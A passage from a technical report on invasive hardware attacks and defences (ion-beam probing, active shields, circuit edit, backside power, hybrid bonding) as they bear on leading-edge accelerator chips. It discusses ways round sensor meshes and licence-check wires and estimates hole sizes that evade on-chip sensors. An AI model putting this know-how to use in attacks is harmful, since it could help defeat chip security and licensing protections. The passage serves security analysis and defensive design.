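The measure is so sensitive to the ratio that doubling it can expose more than half of a target that the same wires had fully protected. Suppose that wires 100 nm wide and 200 nm thick cross 3 µm above the target, one every 400 nm. At a ratio of 5, d is 280 nm and each wire rules out a strip 460 nm wide. The strips overlap, so none of the target is exposed. At a ratio of 10, d is 140 nm and the strips are 180 nm wide, which leaves 220 nm of every 400 nm open, so 55% of the target is exposed.

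Shi and colleagues applied the measure to OpenSPARC T1, an open-source processor core, laid out with a 32 nm design library and no special protection. Assuming a ratio of 10, they found that 82% of the wiring area was exposed for 5,000 signals that stayed in the lowest four metal layers, and 89% for 128 signals with unusually long wires.

These results are hard to reconcile with the opinion of Intel's engineers, who thought attacks from the front were nearly hopeless at the same process size. Part of the explanation is that the exposed-area measure favors the attacker. Shi and colleagues describe their geometry as the attacker's best case, since a real hole would probably have to be wider to make reliable contact. The measure also leaves out any harm from nicked wires and assumes that the attacker has the full layout. Shi and colleagues calculated all their results from layout files without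 drilling any chips, and so did the later studies that use the measure. Exposed area is therefore useful for comparing layouts, but it does not give the chance that an attack will succeed.

The 82% figure also doesn't show how exposed a 3 nm chip would be. Wang and colleagues compared a 90 nm library with a 32 nm one and found that shields protected better at 32 nm, mainly because their wires were closer together. They add that older processes have thicker insulation between layers, which forces the attacker to drill deeper and wider, so the comparison depends on the exact dimensions of each process. The trend suggests that leading-edge stacks cover their low wires better than the 82% figure implies, but none of these studies goes below 32 nm.

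### Where to put a shield

An active shield is a sensor mesh that designers lay over a chip. A circuit sends a changing pattern through the mesh and compares what arrives with a copy that took a protected route. If an attacker cuts a mesh wire, the two no longer match, and the chip erases its secrets or stops working.

The mesh is weak in the top layer, where it is usually placed. Shi and colleagues added such a shield to their OpenSPARC layout, with wires 2 µm wide and 2 µm apart, the finest that the top layer allowed. At a ratio of 5, the shield left only 1.5% of the wire segments beneath it unprotected. This rose to 46% at a ratio of 8 and to 100% at 9, where the holes were too narrow to sever the shield's wide wires.

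A lower shield has finer wires, but the hole is also narrower at that depth. Two later studies from the group calculated which layer best balances these effects. *A Physical Design Flow against Front-side Probing Attacks by Internal Shielding* (Wang, Shi and colleagues) counted only complete cuts. *iPROBE V2* (Gao, Wang and colleagues) appears to have applied a stricter rule, under which the hole must also keep clear of the shield wires. Both used the 32 nm library, which has nine metal layers. The table gives the highest aspect ratio that a shield withstands when the target wire is in the lowest layer.

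| Shield layer | Highest ratio withstood, complete cuts only | Highest ratio withstood, hole must keep clear |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (top) | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | No limit |

A beam with a ratio of 10 gets past every shield in the middle column. Under the stricter rule, the shields on layers 4 and 2 would stop it, but they leave almost no room underneath for the wires they are supposed to protect. Both studies settled on layer 6 as the best practical choice against attacks from the front.

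Wang and colleagues built a shield from wires that the circuit already contained instead of adding a mesh. They chose ordinary signals that switch often and can tolerate some delay, routed them across layer 6 above the sensitive wires, and compared each with a copy below. They tested this on circuits for AES and for DES, an older cipher. At a ratio of 1, this shield reduced the exposed area by 90%. Against the most capable beam in the study, it still reduced the area by 78% for AES and 55% for DES, whereas a conventional shield in the top layer achieved less than 18% for either circuit. The protection starts to weaken at a ratio between about 2 and 4, depending on the depth of the target, but much of it remains at 10.

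Gao and colleagues extended the method to attacks from both sides. They routed the sensitive wires between shields on layers 2 and 8. The area exposed from the front was zero at low ratios and grew as the ratio rose to 10. They had wanted the upper shield on layer 6, but the wires would not all fit, so they moved it to layer 8, which made the front less secure than with a single shield.

| Circuit and shield | Extra delay | Extra power | Extra area | Extra wiring |
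|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES, layer 6 (Wang and colleagues) | 6.0% | 5.9% | 2.3% | 16.9% |
| DES, layer 6 (Wang and colleagues) | 0% | 15.2% | 4.7% | 39.6% |
| AES, layer 6 (Gao and colleagues) | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 11.6% |
| AES, layers 8 and 2 (Gao and colleagues) | 0.6% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 23.7% |

*Defense-in-Depth* (2019) objects that almost all countermeasures cost too much for high-end chips such as processors, whose makers allow very little for security. The objection is fair for a mesh that takes up a whole metal layer, but weaker for the overheads in the table, which apply only to the cipher circuit. That circuit occupies a tiny part of an accelerator's die, so even 40% more wiring inside it would hardly affect the whole chip.

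The overhead may fall further. In 2022 the International Symposium on Physical Design ran a contest that scored layouts of twelve test circuits partly on exposed area. Eslami, Johara and colleagues (2025), in *A Zero-overhead Flow for Security Closure*, used the same circuits and a 45 nm library. Their software first moves sensitive wires to lower layers, then widens other wires above them until no space is left. They claim some of the best scores on these circuits with negligible loss of speed, power or area. They also call their earlier method, *SALSy* (2023), the first of its type to be validated in silicon. That is good evidence that factories can make such layouts, but it doesn't show that the layouts would defeat an ion beam.

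### Ways round a shield

Exposed area measures only how vulnerable a shield is to drilling through its gaps. An attacker can also use the ion beam to lay a new wire between two points of the mesh, then remove the section between them without setting off the alarm. The 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues measures the difficulty of this bypass by the length of wire the attacker must add. By this measure, a mesh made from one long winding wire is the weakest. Bypassing two crossed layers takes about five times as much added wire as bypassing one layer of parallel wires.

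The study tested both approaches, drilling through gaps and rerouting, on a 32 nm system-on-chip that contained a processor and an AES circuit. The data bus, which carries data between the two, was the easiest target for drilling because it was long and more than half of it ran in the top three layers. The key wires inside the AES circuit were the least exposed because they were short and lay below layer 5. The order was reversed for rerouting, because the attacker would have to clear a large area of shield to reach the bus but only a small patch to reach the key wires. The best shield in the study, two crossed layers on 6 and 7, did not fully protect the key wires against either approach.

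A third option is to leave the mesh alone and edit the circuit that raises the alarm. Shi and colleagues cite reports of attackers who had done this, so they doubt that a shield can delay an attack indefinitely, even when its gaps are too narrow for any beam. They think designers should aim to slow attackers down, since many secrets lose their value over time. Delay is enough for passwords that change every month, but a licence check on an accelerator has to hold for as long as the hardware is worth using.

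### Why an edit is harder than a reading

An attacker who only wants to read a key can leave damage unrepaired in parts of the chip that the key doesn't depend on. The chip has to keep working after an edit, so the attacker must repair every essential wire the hole cut and insulate the new metal from everything it passes.

The chip must also keep its timing, because signals have a fixed time to reach their destinations in each clock cycle. A nick in a wire raises its resistance and added metal nearby raises its capacitance, both of which slow the signal. If the signal arrives late, the processor makes errors, perhaps only when hot or at full speed. The ion beam can also slow the transistors themselves. Engineers check for this with ring oscillators, loops of inverters whose frequency drops if a transistor gets slower. According to *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies*, neon did about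 the same damage as gallium on this test, or somewhat less.

Timing would be less of a problem on some of the most important wires. In the licensed chip, the "valid" signal rarely changes, so an attacker's edit that tied its wire to a fixed voltage through slow, resistive metal would still work. The surrounding wires and transistors would still have to run at full speed.

Edited chips can run real software. Livengood and colleagues recall that when Intel first demonstrated its 486 processor, in April 1989, every chip on stage contained an edit. Engineers had cut one wire in the second metal layer and laid a strip of tungsten 400 µm long, and the chips wouldn't have worked without this. Those processors had just over a million transistors and few metal layers.

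It is much harder to find out how often edits succeed today. In *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit*, published in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis*, Akerson (2023) warns that even experts do not succeed every time. He works for Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the instruments, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures. But he gives no success rate, and there do not seem to be any independent figures by process. He also explains that the operator relies heavily on the designer, who knows which wires carry the signals of interest and which of the wires in the way can be cut. Outsiders could recover the layout by imaging but would have to work out for themselves which wires the chip can do without.

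### Edits below 20 nm

EAG Laboratories says it has made circuit edits "at the 7nm scale" for customers who were still developing their chips, despite what it describes as a widespread belief among experts that such edits aren't feasible below 20 nm. This is a vendor's claim in a sales document that doesn't give the number of attempts, how many chips worked or which metal layers were involved.

The brochure's technical details make the claim look narrower. EAG says the smallest possible hole is 100 nm on each side, which would cover about three wires at Intel 18A's 32 nm metal pitch. It also says that on most 20 nm and 28 nm designs no hole is small enough to reach the target directly, so its engineers need special techniques. EAG says edits are possible on any process if the engineers can find a spot with suitable dimensions and clearance, and customers can supply design files to help them.

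Livengood and colleagues report that past edits had needed holes no wider than three to four times the smallest feature of the process. On that basis, they expected to need holes of about 70 nm for 22 nm chips and under 40 nm for 11 nm chips. By its own account, EAG had reached neither figure in 2020. The 14 nm neon trenches show that a beam can cut finely enough, but not that it can complete an edit on a working processor.

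So the belief and the claim can both be partly right. A laboratory may well be able to edit a 7 nm chip at a favourable spot, such as a coarse wire with some free space around it, but not a particular wire in the densest layers. Users of the technique seem to agree. At a meeting reported by ASM International in February 2024, one suggestion was that layout software should check whether a planned edit is viable, which would be unnecessary if the process name alone determined whether an edit was possible.

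In an August 2023 summary from a council of failure analysts, published by ASM International, an Nvidia engineer writes that existing electron and ion beams can no longer resolve the small features of advanced processes. According to the summary, circuit edit needs better imaging inside deep holes and better ways to deposit conductors and insulators, and it is expected to face its greatest challenge when power wiring moves to the back of the chip. Intel engineers, including Joshi and Abtahi, are working on ways to access such chips.

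Instrument makers say their tools are catching up with leading-edge chips. According to an interview in Electronic Design about Thermo Fisher's Centrios HX, gate-all-around chips are easier to damage and need a gentler beam, which the new machine provides. Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* promises precise edits on leading-edge devices without harming performance. Neither source gives success rates, but the machine's development suggests that chip makers still want to edit chips at these sizes.

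How hard a wire is to cut from the front depends largely on its route. If the "valid" signal crosses the die from the checking circuit to the arithmetic units, the attacker can cut it anywhere along the way, including where it runs through the coarse upper layers. A designer can prevent this by keeping the whole path short and in the lower layers. The attacker must then edit the finest wiring, and no published edit from the front appears to have succeeded there on a leading-edge chip.

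The attacker can also avoid the metal stack by going in through the back of the chip. Intel had instruments for editing flip chips this way by 1996, and EAG says it is often the best approach because modern stacks are so tall. Livengood and colleagues, however, thought the back nearly as hard as the front once devices were about 100 nm apart. Still, on accelerators with bare silicon behind the transistors, a denser metal stack is mainly a reason for an attacker to start from the back.

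## Backside power delivery: metal on both sides of the transistors

Attackers go in through the back of a chip because the silicon there is bare. Backside power delivery covers it with metal, which is the best structural argument yet that leading-edge chips are closed to invasive attacks. According to *Backside power delivery*, by the Belgian research centre imec, imec proposed the structure in 2019 to relieve crowded wiring and reduce the voltage lost on the way to the transistors.

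### How manufacturers build it

In Intel's flow, the power wiring goes on last, after the factory has bonded the wafer to its carrier and turned it over. According to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by StatNano (2023), the factory connects the two sides by drilling deep, narrow holes in the silicon while making the transistors and filling them with metal. It later polishes the back until the ends of the metal appear, and builds the power wiring on them. That wiring ends in the pads that connect the chip to its package. A drawing of TSMC's A16 process from the VLSI Symposium (2026) shows the same order: the factory flips the wafer, thins the silicon, makes the contacts, and adds the back wiring.

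Published figures for the thickness of the remaining silicon differ widely. Semiconductor Engineering's account of Intel's process gives 1 to 3 µm. imec's experimental chip had vertical connections 320 nm deep, and Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) puts the thinned wafer at less than 100 nm. These sources probably describe different processes. All the processes remove the thick silicon that infrared microscopes used to image through.

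Smith counts 14 layers of signal wiring on the front of Intel's test chip. The back has four layers of power wiring and another layer that leads to the external connections. Ben Sell, a vice-president of technology development at Intel, describes the back layers as very thick, on the scale of micrometres.

The chip is also mounted the other way up from a conventional flip chip, with its front facing the heat sink and its back facing the circuit board. From the heat sink down, the layers are the carrier's blank silicon, the signal wiring with its coarsest layers on top, the transistors, the power wiring and the package.

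### Where the power reaches the transistor

Intel's PowerVia carries power up beside the transistor to the metal contact on top. TSMC's Super Power Rail connects to the source or drain from directly below. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* (2025) calls PowerVia slightly less sophisticated for this reason. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* also describes an older scheme, imec's buried power rail, in which power from the back first enters a metal rail sunk into the silicon next to the transistors.

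imec compared similar options by simulation. A tall connection beside the transistor, much like PowerVia, takes up room in the cell, so it suits larger cells. A direct contact from below saves that room but is the hardest to manufacture. The makers may converge on it: the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes an experimental Intel transistor that combines PowerVia with direct contacts from the back.

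The difference matters less to an attacker than it seems, because only terminals that need a supply voltage or ground can have a power contact. A drain that carries a signal can't have one, because the contact would hold it at a fixed voltage. So even on A16, the metal that touches the transistors from below connects only to terminals held at a fixed voltage, which carry no secret data.

### Why light no longer gets through

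In optical probing, the laser light must reach the transistor and its reflection must return to the lens. The light can pass through silicon but not through metal wiring. At a wavelength of 1,064 nm, infrared light fades to about a third of its strength within some 12 nm of copper, so a power wire 1 µm thick transmits practically none. Most of the light reflects off the wire and returns to the detector without having reached a transistor.

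Some light might pass through gaps between the wires, but wires in successive layers usually cross, so the gaps seldom line up. Even where they do, a narrow gap spoils the focus, because an immersion lens needs light from a wide range of angles to make a small spot. If a hole 1 µm wide runs straight through 2 µm of back wiring, only rays within about 14° of vertical can reach the transistor centred beneath it. This limits the numerical aperture to about 0.35 in the insulator between the wires. The resolution formula then gives a spot 1.5 µm wide, which is wider than the hole and more than nine times the width of the best lens's spot.

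Light entering from the carrier side passes easily through the carrier's silicon, then meets the whole stack of signal wiring. Photons emitted by the transistors cross the same obstacles only once, but the emission is so faint that this hardly helps.

In a November 2023 roadmap in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a committee with members from Intel, Nvidia and AMD expected back metal to impede most optical methods of failure analysis, including photon emission, laser stimulation and laser probing. It also noted that the metal gate of a gate-all-around transistor shields the channel from light, although a laser might still work through the source and drain.

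Two years later, TSMC confirmed the prediction for its own A16 process. Its conference poster, *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* (2025), states that so little light passes through the thick metal that techniques such as laser stimulation and photon emission are "no longer viable". This is strong evidence because TSMC has no obvious reason to exaggerate a drawback of its own product. But the statement is about light that has to pass through the metal, so it doesn't cover a chip whose metal someone has opened.

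Chambers, a vice-president at Nvidia, which has to debug the chips it buys from TSMC, makes the same point in *Failure Analysis in the AI Era*. He calls the past twenty-odd years a golden age of optical fault isolation, made possible by flip chips and transparent silicon. Now, according to his slides, lasers can't reach the transistors and the photons they emit can't escape.

Optical methods may still be of some use on chips with backside power. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) reports that emission cameras detecting wavelengths up to about 2,500 nm gave better images of these chips than the usual type, but were more expensive and complex. The better images may still be poor if the usual type shows almost nothing. At 2,500 nm, even the best immersion lens would produce a spot about 380 nm wide, which covers about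 14 gate positions on Intel 18A, taking each as 50 nm by 160 nm.

### What the makers use instead

Heat passes through metal that blocks light, so engineers can use lock-in thermography to find faults beneath it. An operator switches the chip's activity on and off at a steady rate while an infrared camera films the surface. Software keeps only the temperature changes that repeat at that rate, which reveals warming far too slight to see in a single frame. In the dynamic version, the chip runs a test pattern, so the method can also find faults that appear only in operation. TSMC's poster describes several defects that engineers found this way on A16. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) reports a similar success on programmable logic from a 2 nm process with backside power.

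The method is coarse, for two reasons. Thermal cameras commonly work at wavelengths of 3 to 5 µm, so a lens in air resolves 1.5 to 2.5 µm at best. Heat also spreads sideways on its way to the surface. In silicon it spreads over a distance of roughly

μ = √(α / πf)

Here α is the thermal diffusivity of silicon, about 0.9 cm²/s, and f is the switching rate. At 100 Hz, μ is about half a millimetre, and at 10 kHz it is about 50 µm. The centre of a warm patch locates its source much more precisely than the width of the patch suggests, but the patches from two sources close together merge into one. Faster switching improves the resolution but weakens the signal.

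Focused X-rays also pass through metal. In X-ray-assisted device alteration, which Chambers describes, the beam disturbs a small group of transistors while a tester runs the chip, typically near the limit at which it begins to fail. If disturbing one place turns a pass into a failure, or the reverse, the transistors there affect the fault. The technique does not measure voltage. Chambers expects a resolution of about a micrometre, even in stacked dies. The drawbacks he lists are that the test has to take place inside a shielded box and that most of the disturbance persists after the beam moves on, unlike a laser's.

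Chambers also considers thermal laser stimulation promising, although TSMC's poster includes laser stimulation among the techniques that have failed. Both can be right if the laser warms the outside of the chip and the heat travels inwards, which would fit Chambers' remark that success falls with distance from the surface. The method matters to an attacker because, according to Krachenfels and colleagues, it is one of the few optical methods that can in principle read a steady signal. However, heat that has crossed several micrometres of metal would warm many cells at once.

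Of these replacements, only electron-beam probing reads voltages directly. It needs an opening in the metal, because the electrons it detects escape only from near the surface. Chipmakers are investing in it. *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation in PowerVia* (Huening, Tong and colleagues, 2024) presented Intel's work on the method and a version of device alteration that uses electrons. Ke and colleagues applied electron-beam probing to A16. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells the instruments, calls the method a "must-have".

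The table compares the methods by how many gate positions on Intel 18A fall inside the spot. The electron-beam width comes from Amini and colleagues' work on a 180 nm chip, so it is only a guide.

| Method | What it detects | Approximate width of spot | Gate positions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best infrared lens, bare silicon | Charge in the transistor | 0.16 µm | 2 to 3 |
| Lock-in thermography | Heat | 2 µm | 400 |
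| Focused X-rays | Effect of a disturbance on a test result | 1 µm | 100 |
| Electron-beam probing | Voltage | 0.035 µm | Less than 1 |

### Finding a fault and reading a bit

Not every success in the makers' laboratories gives an attacker a way to steal a key. Engineers there look for faults, which make a chip behave abnormally. A short circuit gives off heat that a sound circuit doesn't, and a slow transistor makes the chip fail a test it should pass. The engineers can compare the bad chip with a good one, repeat the same test for hours, and stop once they have narrowed the search to a few square micrometres, because they can then cut the chip open there and look.

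To read a stored bit, an attacker has to tell a 0 from a 1 in one particular cell, when both values are normal and the neighbouring cells are also working correctly. A register that holds its value gives off almost the same heat in either state. A register cell on 18A measures roughly 1 µm by 0.17 µm, so about 18 would fit inside a thermal spot 2 µm wide. Focused X-rays would cover four or five at a time and disturb all of them. Thermography might help an attacker find the circuit that checks a licence, if the attacker could make the check repeat at a steady rate and watch for the warm patch, but it is very unlikely to read a key held there. X-rays might alter a circuit, since their effects last, but a beam that wide would make it difficult to alter one transistor without affecting the hundred around it.

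The thermography results on A16 show that the maker can still find defects, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone can extract a secret. The electron-beam work is more relevant. According to Chambers, the technique has enough resolution to map the logic state of single transistors if the analyst can reach them.

### The front now faces the heat sink

Backside power delivery leaves the front of the chip facing the heat sink, where the back used to be. Removing the heat sink exposes the carrier, which contains no circuits. The signal wires are under the carrier, with the coarsest on top. To reach those wires in a conventional flip chip, an attacker has to detach the die from its package and find another way to power it. With backside power, the die can stay in place and draw its power from below.

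Chambers' slides show how engineers take advantage of this. They dock the chip, still on its package and test board, to a vacuum chamber and use the electron beam to read signal wires through small holes made with an ion beam. The holes must avoid anything the test depends on. Chambers considers the approach viable if analysts can create the access, but heavily dependent on circuit edit and on software that picks suitable places from the design files. He also wants designers to add "signal risers", which would bring buried signals up to a level where a probe can reach them. An attacker would not have the design files, and would have risers only if the maker had left them on signals of interest.

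Two consequences seem to follow, although nobody appears to have tested either on a chip with backside power. A "valid" wire in the upper signal layers may be easier to cut than before, because the attacker no longer has to reconnect the chip first. A sensor mesh in the top signal layer, which attackers could long avoid by going in through the back, would again cover the most convenient way in. It would therefore be a mistake to leave out the mesh on the assumption that backside power keeps attackers out.

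The carrier does complicate an edit meant to last. Heat passes through it to reach the heat sink, so an accelerator that must run at full load needs an intact carrier or a good substitute. A small hole is less of a problem than a thinned die.

### Opening the power metal

Backside power delivery makes the transistors harder to reach from behind. The power wiring lies against the package substrate, which brings in the chip's power and signals. Chambers calls getting past the substrate "re-packaging", and expects complex mechanical preparation and circuit edits as well. In Panther Lake, Intel's first high-volume PC processor with PowerVia, a silicon base tile is also in the way, according to TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake18A (16th Gen) Advanced Packaging Quick Look* (2026). Electronics360 adds that metal on the back makes ion-beam work more difficult.

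If an attacker manages all this and gets the chip running again with its back exposed, whether it would keep working with a hole in its power wiring depends on the hole's depth and width. The lowest layer has to stay because its rails feed the transistors directly. The thick layers behind it form a grid, so current can flow around a gap and along the remaining rails.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Assume that the circuit draws 1 W per square millimetre at 0.75 V, that each row of cells is 160 nm high, and that each row has one rail with a resistance of 20 Ω per micrometre, about right for a copper wire 50 nm across. If current enters a rail from both ends of the window, the largest loss of voltage is

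V = I × R / 8

where I is the current that one row draws inside the window and R is the resistance of the rail across it. Both grow with the width of the window, so the loss grows with the square of the width.

| Width of window | Current per row | Resistance of rail | Voltage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µm | 1.1 µA | 100 Ω | 0.013 mV |
| 50 µm | 11 µA | 1,000 Ω | 1.3 mV |
| 500 µm | 110 µA | 10,000 Ω | 130 mV |

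imec allowed a loss of 35 mV in its own design study. On these assumptions a window 50 µm wide would be harmless and one 500 µm wide would stop the circuit. Real rails and sudden bursts of current would change the figures, but the smaller windows leave a wide margin. The chip might not notice them either. In the VLSI Symposium's summary, Intel describes temperature and voltage sensors spaced less than 216 µm apart, with an error of 2.1 mV on 18A. They are for managing heat, and a 50 µm window would fit between them and shift the voltage by less than their error.

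The attacker wouldn't regain the old optical view, because the surviving rails would lie too close together for infrared light to pass cleanly between them. An electron beam has a better chance, because the drains that carry signals have no power contacts and should lie between the rails under a thin layer of silicon or insulator. Chambers' slides on backside power include a frequency map taken from the exposed undersides of transistors, which suggests that engineers can keep a circuit switching in this state. The slide doesn't identify the chip or explain how much of its power wiring remained. Chambers also warns that wiring the chip needs, in the package or the back metal, may block access, so an attacker may be unable to reach a crucial target.

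### Less silicon in the way

An attacker who does get through the metal benefits from the manufacturer's thinning. On a conventional chip, reaching the transistors from behind means removing hundreds of micrometres of silicon and stopping just short of the circuits. The die that Amini and colleagues thinned to 25 µm cracked in use. On a chip with backside power, the factory has already thinned the silicon very evenly to a few micrometres or less and bonded the result to a stiff carrier. Covic and colleagues assumed 100 nm of remaining silicon when they modelled whether an attacker could drill contacts to neighbouring transistors. Reaching that thickness used to require delicate preparation, but chips may now leave the factory close to it. Visible-light probing, which needs a die about 10 µm thick, would also become easier wherever the metal had been removed.

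Analysts already strip the backside metal from chips that don't have to keep working. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* describes removing the back power layers to reach the active layer of the transistors through the connections beneath those layers. TechInsights' *Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization* (2026) reports an outside commercial laboratory's measurements of the electrical behaviour of both types of logic transistor on an 18A processor. In such measurements, fine probes normally power each transistor directly, so the chip doesn't have to run. The measurements reveal no stored secret, but they show that a well-equipped outsider can still reach the transistors of a chip with backside power when it isn't running.

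In *Physical Attack Protection Techniques for IC Chip Level Hardware Security*, Nagata, Miki and Miura (2022) expected that greater complexity in a chip's cross-section would make attackers hesitate, but that the most capable ones could borrow advanced techniques from defect analysis. The evidence on backside power supports both points. Backside power removes the cheapest and most successful way of reading a running chip, but it leaves electron-beam routes that makers are developing and that no one has publicly used to take a key.

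### Back metal that detects tampering

A power grid is passive, so nothing on the chip reacts to a hole small enough for the circuit to keep working. In *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices*, Miki, Nagata and colleagues (2020) used back metal to detect tampering. They thinned the silicon of a 130 nm chip to 40 µm and buried a single copper wire in its back, winding to and fro across the whole die. The wire was 15 µm wide and 10 µm thick, with gaps of 10 µm. A detector on the front sends less than 150 nA through it and raises an alarm when the current stops.

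The researchers tested three kinds of interference:

- When they cut the wire with a green laser, the detector raised the alarm immediately.
- When they touched a probe to the back to record electrical noise from a circuit that computes digital signatures, bare silicon gave away a pattern that depended on the key. On the copper, the signal was 26.4 dB weaker, or less than 1/400 of the power, and the pattern disappeared from the waveform.
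- When they aimed an infrared laser at the copper, the voltage in the silicon beneath didn't change. When they aimed at a gap, it jumped, which could have flipped a stored bit.

The detector took up only 0.0025% of the chip's area, but it requires extra manufacturing steps. Its obvious weakness is the gaps in the copper, which make up 40% of the pattern and easily fit an infrared spot 1 µm wide. Miki and colleagues recommend placing the sensitive registers under the copper, which is wide enough to cover them at the 130 nm node.

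An attacker might also work while the power is off. The researchers reply that the detector will notice a broken wire as soon as the chip restarts, and that an attack has to take place while the circuit is running. But an attacker could bridge the gap before switching the chip on. To detect this, the researchers propose extra wires between the loops, held at the supply voltage, so that a bridge touching one sets off the alarm. This version would probably not stop a laboratory with a focused ion beam, which can lay metal far more finely than 10 µm. The researchers used a laser in their cutting test, and they expect later versions to need much finer wires.

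Amini, at the Technical University of Berlin, used light instead, on the grounds that no cheap electrical connection existed between the front and back of a chip. A film on the back of the chip blocks infrared light and reflects it differently at different angles. The chip shines light at the film from inside and checks the reflection to detect damage to the film.

Backside power removes the reason for avoiding electrical connections between front and back, since the factory now routinely makes huge numbers of them. In principle, a designer could run a sensor wire among the power wires at a pitch far finer than Kobe's. The makers' published descriptions of PowerVia and Super Power Rail mention power wiring and capacitors on the back, but no sensor. imec is studying whether clock and other signals could also move to the back, which would make a sensor easier to include but also expose live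 signals there for an attacker to read.

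## Hybrid bonding: transistors buried between stacked dies

Hybrid bonding can put a second working die over the target. This die is harder to cut through than backside power metal. A power grid has spare capacity, so an attacker may be able to cut a small window in it without stopping the chip, but the attacker can't easily tell which of the second die's circuits the chip can do without.

### From solder bumps to copper joints

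Each surface in a hybrid bond is a layer of insulator with copper pads set into it. In Electronic Device Failure Analysis (2026), Kottur, Arjunamahanthi and colleagues explain how manufacturers join two such surfaces. The factory polishes both flat to within a few nanometres, cleans and chemically activates them, then aligns them and brings them together. The insulators stick first. Heat then makes copper atoms diffuse between each pair of pads until the pair becomes one continuous piece of metal.

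*Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (Deric, Mitard and colleagues, 2024) gives a pitch of 35 to 55 µm for microbumps, the small solder bumps that connect dies to an interposer. An interposer is a slab of silicon that carries wiring between side-by-side dies. Imec considers 25 µm possible with microbumps today, according to *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025). By comparison, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* puts the pitch of TSMC's hybrid bonds at 9 µm in 2023 and 6 µm in 2025, with 4.5 µm planned for 2029. The number of joints that fit in a given area is inversely proportional to the square of the pitch.

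| Connection | Pitch | Joints per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Microbumps on an interposer | 35 to 55 µm | 330 to 820 |
| Finest microbumps | 25 µm | 1,600 |
| TSMC hybrid bonds, 2023 | 9 µm | 12,300 |
| TSMC hybrid bonds, 2025 | 6 µm | 27,800 |
| TSMC hybrid bonds, planned for 2029 | 4.5 µm | 49,400 |
| imec research on whole wafers | 0.25 µm | 16 million |

Products lag behind these figures. Fujitsu's Monaka, a data-centre processor due in volume in 2027, still uses a 9 µm pitch.

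Most AI accelerators don't yet use hybrid bonding between their processor dies. Tom's Hardware calls TSMC's interposer packaging the de facto standard for advanced AI processors and says customers have been slower to adopt TSMC's hybrid bonding. Electronic Design's *Seeing the Unseen in 3D-Stacked Semiconductors* (2026) describes Nvidia's B100 as two very large accelerator dies with stacked memory along their edges. Dies placed side by side all have their backs towards the heat sink, so an attacker can reach each one as if it were packaged alone.

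AMD's MI300 is an exception. Vardaman describes a version with three processor dies and six accelerator dies, all hybrid-bonded onto four input/output dies. She classes this as stacking logic on logic, although Tom's Hardware says it is unclear when TSMC's customers will do that. They probably disagree about whether an input/output die counts as logic.

### Face-to-back and face-to-face

In a face-to-back stack, the front of the upper die meets the back of the lower one. TechInsights' *AMD Ryzen 9 7950X3D Advanced Packaging Process Flow Analysis* (2025) notes that this arrangement reached the market first. SemiAnalysis' *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* describes a cross-section of AMD's V-Cache, a memory die bonded to a processor die in this way. The lower die lies face down, so power and signals for the upper die must pass through it in vertical wires called through-silicon vias.

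Broadcom, which designs custom AI accelerators, stacks dies face to face by joining their top metal layers directly. Signals between the dies then don't need through-silicon vias, which are large and take up room among the transistors. Tom's Hardware gives a density of 1,500 signals per square millimetre for a real face-to-back design and 14,000 for face-to-face. Connections to the package still need vias, and SemiWiki explains that wiring on the back of one die distributes these connections.

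The table shows what lies between an attacker and the transistors in each arrangement, assuming the package connections are under the lower die and the heat sink is above the upper one.

| Target | From the heat-sink side | From the package side |
|---|---|---|
| Die beside others on an interposer | Bare silicon | Its own metal stack, interposer, substrate |
| Upper die of a stack | Bare silicon | Its own metal stack, lower die, substrate |
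| Lower die, face-to-back | Whole upper die, thinned silicon | Its own metal stack, substrate |
| Lower die, face-to-face | Whole upper die, its own metal stack | Thinned silicon, package wiring, substrate |

Stacking therefore doesn't protect the back of the upper die, though the upper die's metal blocks infrared light from reaching the lower one. In a face-to-face stack, the lower transistors may be partly visible from the package side if the wiring there is sparse. To exploit this view, an attacker would have to remove the substrate and power the chip some other way, and nobody appears to have published such an attempt.

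Backside power, as in a base die made with Intel's 18A-PT, would make that view worse. A TSMC executive told Tom's Hardware that A16 will be stackable too. TSMC (2026) plans to offer two-die stacks made with A14, a later process, in 2029.

Cooling largely determines which die goes on top. AMD put MI300's processor and accelerator dies on top so that their heat could pass straight through their silicon to the heat sink. Monaka also has its 2 nm processor dies above 5 nm memory dies. The original V-Cache had the memory on top, but an accelerator's arithmetic units give off so much heat that they are likely to be in the upper die, where an attacker can reach them.

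### Taking a stack apart

An engineer can remove a soldered die by melting the solder. A hybrid bond has no solder, and its copper melts at 1,085 °C, far above what the circuits can survive. Prying the dies apart would tear metal and insulator along an unpredictable path.

Rejoining the separated dies would be harder still. Vardaman gives an alignment accuracy of better than 0.3 µm for hybrid bonds, compared with roughly 3 to 10 µm for microbumps. A stray particle can also leave a gap in the bond. At a 9 µm pitch, a 100 mm² die has about 1.2 million joints. An attacker who separated the dies would also lose any function the missing die performed for the other, such as supplying data or storing results.

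Engineers who only want to inspect one die have similar trouble. Zhang writes in *The EDFAS FA Technology Roadmap Die-Level Post-Isolation Domain Technical Summary* that complex packages make it difficult to prepare the target die without damaging the other components.

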